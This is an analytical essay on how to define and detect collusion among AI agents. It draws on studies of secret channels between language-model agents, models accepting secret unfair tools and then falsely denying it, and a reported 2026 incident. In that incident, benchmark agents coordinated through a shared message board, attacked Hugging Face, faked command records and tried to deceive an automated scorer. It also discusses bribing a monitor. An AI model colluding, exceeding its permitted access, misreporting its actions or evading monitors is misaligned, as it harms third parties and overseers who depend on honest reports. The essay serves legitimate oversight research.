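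Some training methods, such as other-play, discourage conventions, while others expose a program to many different partners so that it learns to adapt. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1, programs trained by other-play could only guess, and would match one time in ten. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a method that lets partners form a convention during the game. Each agent observes what the other is attending to, so both can converge on the same option. This approach outperformed competing methods in three test games.

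### What language models consider natural

Language models can also use the wording of a game's description. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested how well this works in a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, or she can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

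Partners who know what the light means earn 10 every time, while partners who interpret it independently agree half the time and average zero. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so it is the best choice with a stranger.

Pairs of different leading models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither meaning had an inherent advantage but still switched the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning of "on". Some smaller models, such as Qwen3-14B, did better by removing the wall. More capable models weren't reliably better or worse.

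The experiment is also relevant to the worry that two copies of a program may cooperate in four-player chess without prior contact. Gemini 3 Pro used the same signal consistently, so it coordinated well with itself, but GPT-5.2 did not. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games instead of 75. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two copies of a model therefore don't always share a convention, even when they act as if they do.

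When Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short statement of general principles for coordinating with strangers, the models consistently chose the safe 5 points. Like other-play, the statement is a prior agreement, but it doesn't specify what the light means.

### Prearrangement without a victim

Suppose an investigator watches two players both choose the third lever five rounds in a row. Strangers choosing at random among the nine better levers would match in all five rounds about one time in 59,000. The investigator can be almost certain that the players share some history, and can check by replacing one of them with a stranger.

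A rule against prearrangement would apply to this pair if they had talked beforehand. But nobody has lost anything, so they are not colluding under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition.

We can add a third player who has no moves and loses one point to each partner whenever the partners match. Each partner then averages 1 point, compared with 0.11 for strangers choosing among the nine levers, and the third player loses 2 points on average instead of 0.22. The partners are now strongly collusive, since no partner or stranger could gain by switching levers on their own. The partners make the same choices as they did without the third player, and a cross-play test would give the same result.

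### A team with a private channel

Even in a real team with a shared goal, two members may pursue a goal of their own at the others' expense. *Colosseum* looks for such coalitions among language-model agents. It builds on the test environment from *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), where agents communicate by posting on shared message boards called blackboards. An agent can read only the boards it belongs to.

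The researchers set up each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, such as which job to do, and several functions score different combinations of choices. The team's goal is to maximise the total,

$$F(x) = \sum_k f_k(x_{S_k}),$$

where $x$ lists everyone's choices and $x_{S_k}$ contains the ones that matter to function $f_k$. This gives an auditor a definite best result for comparison, at least when the problem is small enough to solve.

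In the main experiments, six agents divide up programming jobs, each claiming at most one. The team gains points for each job claimed, with more for urgent ones. It loses points for any job that two agents claim and for the work itself, depending on how long the job takes and how well it suits the agent. In one run, a one-hour review would have lost the team 1.12 points if an agent called Gillian did it and 1.75 if Stefania did. Stefania suggested that Gillian take it. Jobs that suited neither of them would have lost the team 24 to 60 points.

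Unlike a chessboard, this environment hides some of the relevant facts:

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| The skills, time and urgency of each job | Every agent |
| An agent's own skills, available hours and costs | That agent, unless it told the others |
| Messages on a main board | The members of that board, in some layouts the whole team |
| Messages on the secret channel | Only the two agents it connected |

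The researchers compared three conditions. In the control condition, there was no secret channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents had one, but their instructions presented it like any other channel and did not hint that they should collude. In the prompted condition, the instructions said that the two agents belonged to a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward.

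### Regret and coalition advantage

*Colosseum* defines collusion by how much the team loses. A coalition $S$ is $\Delta$-collusive if its choices $\tilde x_S$, together with the other agents' baseline choices $\bar x_{-S}$, leave the team at least $\Delta$ points short of the best result $x^\star$:

$$F(x^\star) - F(\tilde x_S, \bar x_{-S}) \ge \Delta.$$

Because the best possible result may be out of reach, the researchers interpret $x^\star$ in practice as what the team achieves when nobody colludes.

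A second measure shows who did well. It uses each agent's regret which, like a seller's, holds everyone else's choices fixed. For agent $i$, this is

$$\delta_i(x) = \max_{x'_i} r_i(x'_i, x_{-i}) - r_i(x),$$

where $r_i$ is the part of the team's reward credited to agent $i$. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it:

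$$\frac{1}{n-|S|}\sum_{i \notin S} \delta_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i(x),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. It is positive when the outsiders missed better options than the coalition did.

Here is a simpler team of three, with the reward each agent would earn for each job:

| | Design | Code | Test | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim** | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| **Lee** | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
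| **Mo** | 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose nobody can gain by claiming a job that someone else has taken, and that Kim and Lee are a coalition. Three possible outcomes are:

| Jobs of Kim, Lee and Mo | Rewards | Team total | Shortfall | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Test, Design | 9, 8, 12 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Design, Code, Manual | 10, 9, 6 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Design, Code, Test | 10, 9, 2 | 21 | 8 | 4 |

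In the second outcome, Kim and Lee each gain a point by taking jobs that leave Mo 6 points worse off than in the first outcome. They are weakly collusive relative to the best result for the team, but their coalition advantage is zero. With design already taken, Mo has made the best choice available and has no regret. The measure therefore misses coalitions that take the good jobs before others can.

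It does detect the third outcome, where Mo tests the program although writing the manual was still available and would have earned 4 points more. Kim may have told Mo that somebody else was writing the manual, or Mo may have overlooked that task. The numbers would be the same in either case.

### Plans without results, and results without plans

The researchers also had another language model read the agents' messages and score them for signs of collusion from 0 to 5. Its scores often disagreed with the regret measures, so *Colosseum* distinguishes three types of collusion. Collusion is direct when both the messages and the actions indicate it, attempted when only the messages do, and hidden when only the actions do.

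In the study's first version, adding a secret channel produced all three types of colluder among the six models compared. The researchers classified Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini as direct colluders, two versions of Kimi K2 as attempted colluders, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini as hidden colluders. They ran each model only ten times per condition.

One of the Kimi K2 versions wrote some of the most suspicious messages, even without instructions to collude. In one run, an agent called Zelda learned that Francesco was taking a job and told its partner on the secret channel that it would claim the same job on the main board, which should make Francesco switch to another. Zelda then reported that the plan was working perfectly.

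But Kimi K2 coalitions gained little from such plans. To check whether other agents had already taken the better jobs, the researchers let the coalition choose first and counted only the jobs still available. Neither made a significant difference. The coalition failed at least partly because its agents chose poorly when better jobs were available.

Kimi K2 coalitions gained a larger advantage when told simply to maximise the coalition's reward than when also encouraged to deceive and manipulate.

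The current version of *Colosseum* tests 19 models, again with ten runs each. Each run in the unprompted condition has a matching control run of the same problem. Across all the models, adding a secret channel had these effects:

| Measure | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion score from messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

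The channel clearly changed what the agents wrote, but it may have had no effect on which of them did better. Models whose messages became more suspicious didn't tend to gain more advantage, and the correlation between the two changes was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

The higher scores also don't necessarily mean that the agents intended to harm anyone. On one of the scoring guides, mild coordination that could be normal cooperation earns 2 points out of 5. Two agents who privately agree not to claim the same job could therefore raise the score. The scoring seems reasonably reliable, because when three people rated 36 of the transcripts, the model's ratings matched their consensus about as well as an individual person's did.

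The researchers extended GPT-4.1-mini's test to 50 pairs of runs because it had shown a large gain in advantage in the 19-model comparison. The secret channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 points (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30), while its collusion score rose by only 0.13. This is the study's best evidence that a coalition can benefit without saying much that looks suspicious. But the researchers describe the finding as exploratory, and if the 50 pairs include the original ten, whose striking results led them to pick this model, the estimate is probably somewhat too high.

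### Whether regret separates collusion from incompetence

Honest teams also fall short of the best result. Nakamura and colleagues scored teams of GPT-4.1 agents on a scale from the worst possible result (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent). Teams with no adversary averaged 83 per cent at scheduling meetings, 66 per cent at running household appliances and 58 per cent at choosing outfits. An auditor who treated every shortfall as collusion would therefore accuse honest teams.

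Deliberate sabotage can lower a team's score by much less than this ordinary shortfall. In the same study, adding an adversarial agent to a meeting-scheduling team of GPT-4.1-mini agents lowered the team's average score from 81.8 to 81.7, while the scores of honest teams had a spread of 9 points. The attack was weak, but the effect of a stronger one could also be indistinguishable from variation of this size.

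Coalition advantage deals with incompetence better because it compares members of the same team. If all the agents are equally prone to mistakes and the researchers choose two at random, the pair should have no advantage on average. Running the same problem with and without the secret channel also controls for the problem's difficulty. Over many runs, these precautions make the experiment a fair test of the channel's effect.

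They help much less in judging a single run. In the GPT-4.1-mini follow-up, the change in the coalition's advantage had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points across pairs of runs, more than three times the average effect. If the changes were normally distributed, the secret channel would increase the coalition's advantage in only about 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if it had no effect. An auditor would need about 75 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect. A company investigating its own agents may have only one log, with no matching run in which the suspected agents couldn't talk privately.

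Coalition advantage can increase reliably without anyone being harmed. Suppose two agents use a private channel to compare their skills, and each avoids a mistake that would have lost it 3 points. Their regret falls by 3 and their coalition advantage rises by 3, although the other agents do exactly as well as before. The channel helps the pair as a convention helps partners in the lever game. To tell whether the channel harmed anyone, the auditor has to compare the other agents' rewards with what they would have earned without it.

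The team's total result can also hide collusion. *Colosseum* includes a hospital task in which some agents schedule patients and another, the provisioner, controls a shared stock of supplies. The researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves while leaving the team's result largely unchanged. Coalitions that included the provisioner gained an advantage over the other agents while the team did about as well as an honest one, so a test based on the team's shortfall would not have detected them.

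Other coalitions had instructions to damage the team even if they harmed themselves too. Those that included the provisioner caused large losses, which the shortfall would reveal. But if the coalition members lose too, they aren't colluding under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition. A badly confused provisioner could cause similar losses without any coalition.

Messages can help an auditor distinguish a plan from a mistake, if the auditor can read them. In another experiment with 40 pairs of runs, a monitor read the secret channel of coalitions instructed to collude and reported any coordination on the public board. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor had instructions to flag agents who privately divided up jobs, whether or not they discussed the effect on anyone else, so it would also report two honest agents who had used the channel only to avoid claiming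 the same job.

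## Is secrecy necessary? Secret tools in two games and the 2026 message board

The pairs in *Colosseum* had no choice about the private channels the researchers gave them. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead asked language models whether they wanted such an advantage. They offered an agent in a four-player game a tool, which they described as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Nobody told the other two players.

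The secret channel tool let the partners send each other private messages, and the secret hint tool gave them both the same strategic advice, such as never to challenge each other.

### What the agents could see

The researchers used two games. One of them, Liar's Bar, is a bluffing game with hidden cards. Each round has a target card, such as the king, and players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming that they all match it. Only the next player may challenge the claim. If the claim is false, the bluffer pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, and if it is true, the challenger does. The game ends when one player is left.

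In Cleanup, four agents move simultaneously around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. Apples stop growing when the river becomes too polluted, but cleaning it earns no points. An agent can also "zap" a neighbour, freezing it for five steps.

| Who could see it | Liar's Bar | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents | Claims, results of challenges, cards revealed by challenges | The whole grid, with its apples, pollution and players |
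| One agent | Its own hand | Nothing |
| The two partners | Their messages or the hint | Their messages or the hint |

In Liar's Bar, partners can use the channel to share facts about the game that outsiders lack. Of the 1,869 messages the researchers analysed, about 80 per cent revealed the sender's hand and 74 per cent contained a promise not to challenge the partner. In Cleanup, everyone already sees the grid, so partners have only their plans to share. Outsiders can also see who freezes whom, so only the agreement is secret, not the moves that carry it out.

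### Who accepted the tools

Zeng and Rudzicz tested twelve models with six versions of the offer. The baseline version called the tool secret and unfair. A neutral version still said that access was private but dropped the hostile language. A third version removed only the reference to the game's designer, and a fourth removed only the statement that the tool was unfair. The last two raised ethical concerns, and one of them also threatened penalties.

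Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time under the baseline offer. The researchers later tried the baseline and neutral offers on four newer models, which are the last four in the table:

| | Channel, called unfair | Hint, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the original models | 100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
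| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A model that refuses a tool labelled unfair may therefore accept the same tool without the label. The two models that had originally refused did not accept every tool with a neutral description. When the researchers described comparable tools neutrally but made them available to every player, Qwen2.5-72B never accepted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted at most 37 per cent of the time.

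A warning about ethical concerns cut acceptance of the tool to 16 per cent or less among the eight larger models in the original group. This is a weak safeguard in practice, because someone supplying such a tool for a bad purpose has no reason to include the warning.

One model's refusal can also keep other models from forming alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint under the baseline offer, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Claude always declined, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance.

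### Whether the partners gained

Zeng and Rudzicz measured the effects on play using four small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They tested for weak collusion, as Foxabbott and colleagues define it, against a baseline of games without tools. They didn't test for strong collusion, because language models may not play equilibria.

In Liar's Bar, the partners' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game with the channel. The outsiders averaged 3.06 points, compared with 3.89 in the corresponding games without a tool. On these averages, the partners were weakly collusive. But each partner gained over 21 points on average and each outsider lost less than one, so most of the gain didn't come at the outsiders' expense.

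Some of it may not have required a partner at all. A player earns 2 points for challenging a bluff, loses 1 for challenging an honest claim, and earns 2 for letting an honest claim pass. If the chance of a bluff is $p$, and we leave aside the points for survival and elimination, challenging is better only when

$$2p - (1-p) > 2(1-p),$$

that is, when $p$ is above 0.6. The future partners bluffed about 44 per cent of the time. If the others bluffed about as often, challenging earned 0.32 points on average and staying quiet earned 1.12. Yet before the channel became active, the partners challenged 98 per cent of the time. Any of them could have scored more simply by challenging less.

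With the channel, the partners' challenge rate fell to 31 per cent. While an outsider was still playing, the promises alone should have removed only about half of the challenges, because only the next player can challenge and so at most one partner could challenge the other. The drop was larger than that, so the partners must also have challenged outsiders less, or spent many turns alone together after the outsiders were out. A fairer baseline would include agents that had received public advice to challenge less often.

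The results in Cleanup are almost the reverse. These are average scores per agent per game, before and after each tool became active:

| | Partners before | Partners after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Secret hint | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

The outsiders' scores fell almost to zero, but neither change in the partners' scores was statistically significant, and their average fell when they had the channel. The four agents' combined total fell from about 25 apples per game to 12 or 13. The outsiders almost stopped cleaning the river, which may explain why the partners gained so little from having two fewer rivals.

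Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the partners gained, because their cumulative scores ended above those in the runs without tools. However, those totals include games from before the tools were active, so they are weaker evidence than a rise afterwards would be. Judging by the scores in the table, the channel in Cleanup led to something closer to sabotage than collusion.

### The message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a software repository, and some found they could leave messages in it.

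The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers gained access to private data and parts of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages passing through the repository.

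The message board showed agents less than a fully visible game board would. They could read each other's posts, but they couldn't see what others were doing in their own workspaces or be sure who had written a message. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, and at least 19 agents later published keys so that others could check their signatures.

Most of the agents seem to have wanted to pass their test by cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved through the specified weakness. The agents worked out how to produce the required data without breaking into anything, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject the result. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, the check they feared didn't exist, and they could have passed by submitting the data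 they already had.

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could be counted under more than one motive. AI systems classified the reasoning, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

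### Gains, losses and agents that gave up their own chances

Even if we count Hugging Face as a player, so that the gain-and-loss definition has a victim, the attackers' gains are hard to establish. An agent with an impossible task may have done better with the board than alone, since the board gave it data that would have earned a pass. But METR doesn't know what most agents finally submitted, and many important ones stopped running suddenly on 12 July, probably before submitting anything.

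Some agents also seem to have lost by taking part. Rose and colleagues say that no agent ended up worse off, but METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs. Other agents pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. One agent with a large remaining budget considered what it would give up by ending its run early, then decided that its chances were "maybe already near zero" and agreed.

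If agents like this one did give up a real chance of passing, they can't be colluders under the gain-and-loss definition, and they even meet its condition for victims. This is odd because they were some of the most committed members of the group. It happens because the definition measures each agent by its own score, when some of them were apparently trying to raise everyone's.

Rose and colleagues define collusion by communication that leads to harmful actions rather than by payoffs, which fits the incident better. There is also evidence that the messages caused the harm. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted a working version. Within hours, more than 90 per cent were taking part. The agents had never encountered Hugging Face's defences, and most would have had no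 reason to look for them without the board.

### Collusion as secret agreement

Some people discussing the incident online objected that others were calling it collusion without asking whether the agents had kept their agreement secret. One reader defined collusion as a secret agreement. On this view, agents that work together on a large programming task are cooperating if they would readily tell an outsider about it and colluding if they would try to hide it.

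These agents seldom seemed to be hiding from people. According to METR, a search of the transcripts for deception found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding human detection. Many people still said that the agents had colluded, and a researcher who had followed the discussion had never seen anyone object that there was no secret. He added that friends planning a surprise birthday party have a secret agreement, but few would call it collusion.

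A defender of the secrecy definition can exclude the party by also requiring harm. The incident is harder to reconcile with the definition. The reader argued that the agents obviously wanted secrecy because they tried to delete records of their actions. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. But in the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, and the faked records were small tests.

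This evidence has limits. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but couldn't rule this out, and noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent on the board also called the board a "covert mailbox", although it may have meant only that the repository's designers hadn't intended that use.

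Another reader pointed out that failing to report something isn't the same as keeping it secret, particularly if nobody has said what to report. Telling an agent to disclose everything would be useless because people couldn't read it all, and telling it to disclose anything surprising would leave it to decide what counts as surprising.

One practical argument for keeping secrecy in the definition is that, while people can still shut AI systems down, the most dangerous plans against people would usually have to be secret. A search for secret agreements would therefore find most of what matters, though it might have missed the 2026 message board. For investigations of such incidents, METR treats whether an agent took active steps to deceive people and whether different instances of a model colluded as separate questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent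 root cause investigations*.

### Undesirable cooperation

Hammond and colleagues define collusion more simply as undesirable cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adopts much the same definition. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face without requiring anyone to measure the agents' gains or show that they were hiding.

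However, it leaves open whose wishes count. Firms that agree to keep prices high have solved a coordination problem from their own point of view, but their customers see a cartel. Two AI companies that agreed to slow down their training would also be limiting competition, although many people would want them to. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of separating beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the "boundary problem", and note that the distinction depends on context.

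Some participants in the online discussion proposed social disapproval as the test for collusion. If a friend helps someone improve a business plan, competitors may lose customers, but most societies accept that kind of harm, whereas they disapprove if the same two people plan a fraud. This test matches ordinary usage well, but nobody can use it to tell from a record of actions whether people colluded without also knowing which norms to apply.

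### When the victim is the attacker

The gain-and-loss definition does not appear to depend on anyone's approval in this way, but an objection from the same discussion shows that it can give strange results. Suppose an AI agent tries to break into a data centre, a second AI system monitoring it reports the attempt, and a human shuts the agent down. The human and the monitor have gained and the agent has lost, so the agent could complain that they colluded against it.

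Some numbers make the problem more exact. Suppose reporting costs the monitor 1 point and reading the report costs the human 1 point. If the monitor reports and the human reads, each receives 3 points and the agent loses 5. Otherwise the agent loses nothing and nobody receives anything. The results are then:

| | Human reads | Human doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports** | Monitor 2, human 2, agent −5 | Monitor −1, human 0, agent 0 |
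| **Monitor stays silent** | Monitor 0, human −1, agent 0 | Monitor 0, human 0, agent 0 |

Reporting and reading is an equilibrium, and so is doing neither. Relative to doing neither, the human and the monitor are strongly collusive when they report and read. The game has the same structure as take-or-pass, where two players took points from a third, but here most people would want the human and the monitor to succeed.

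Now suppose the agent pays the monitor 4 points to stay silent, and the human, expecting no report, doesn't read. The monitor ends with 4 points, the agent with −4 and the human with 0. Compared with reporting and reading, the monitor and the agent both gain and the human loses, so the bribe is weakly collusive. The definition counts both the honest report and the bribe as collusion, each relative to a different baseline. To condemn only the bribe, we have to say that the human was entitled to a report and the agent wasn't entitled to silence.

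The reader who favoured the secrecy definition replied that reporting isn't collusion if the monitor tells the agent that it reports to the human. But an overseer may have a good reason not to tell the agent about the reporting. In the study by Zeng and Rudzicz, Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutrally described channel when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator, and always refused it when the prompt did, even when told that the evaluator couldn't inspect the decision. An agent might therefore behave unusually well around a monitor that announced itself, but a hidden monitor would be party to a secret agreement against the agent.

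### Why the verdicts differ

The table applies the four definitions to both games, the message board and the monitor:

| | Gains and losses | Communication and harm | Secret agreement | Undesirable cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel in Liar's Bar | Yes, on average scores | Yes, if targeting outsiders counts as harmful | Yes | Yes, for the outsiders |
| Channel in Cleanup | Doubtful | Yes, if freezing outsiders counts as harmful | Yes | Yes, for the outsiders |
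| Attack on Hugging Face | Unclear | Yes | Disputed | Yes, for OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Monitor reports to a human | Yes, relative to silence | No, if reporting counts as harmless | Only if they hide it from the agent | Not for the human |

Part of the disagreement is about who can be a victim. The outsiders in the two games had their own scores, but Hugging Face had none. If harm is measured only by scores, the only possible victims of the attack are the agents that gave up their own runs.

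The definitions also depend on who sets the rules. The baseline offer in the secret-tools study said that the game's designer had chosen to provide the tool, so an agent could have reasoned that the rules allowed it. Zeng and Rudzicz reply that the tools are collusive, whatever the game's mechanics allow, because they give two players an advantage that the others haven't agreed to and can't detect. They also found that removing the reference to the designer made little difference to how often most models accepted the tool.

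The message-board agents had clearer instructions. They were supposed to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. But they developed rules of their own. An agent could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from acting, and one agent that had obtained someone else's credentials noted that no rule on the board prohibited their use. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed an agent's proposal for a deceptive change to Hugging Face's private files, it suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying because the board had approved it. The board had no authority to approve it, and an investigator who judged the agents by their own rules would miss the harm.

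Finally, whether an agreement is secret depends on whom it is hidden from. The partners in the two games hid theirs from the other players, while the experimenters knew everything. The agents on the message board openly recruited other agents and seem to have given little thought to the people at OpenAI, but they tried to deceive the scorer. They also didn't warn Hugging Face, and the agent that proposed the deceptive change gave it an innocent-sounding description. The attack meets the secrecy definition if secrecy from the victim is enough, but probably doesn't if the agreement has to be secret from the agents' overseers.

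Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether the newer models would hide an earlier decision from an observer. After a model had accepted a neutrally described tool, they asked it whether it had done so. Three of the four models sometimes falsely denied it, 72 times in 456 trials, and had kept the tool in 65 of those cases. Nearly all the denials came when the observer could see only the model's report, not the record of its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time under those conditions, but it also often denied accepting tools that were open to everyone, so its denials don't show that it was specifically hiding collusion. The two OpenAI models made false denials only about private tools, although the comparison with open ones rests on very few trials. An investigator should therefore check the system's records before relying on the agents' own reports.

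None of this shows how much secrecy contributed to the harm. In Cleanup, the outsiders could see every move the partners made and still ended up with almost nothing. The study compared secret tools with no tools, but not with a channel that all four agents could read. Secrecy would have added little if the outsiders did just as badly with such a channel, but it would have been an important part of the harm if they used the messages to avoid the partners or form their own alliance.
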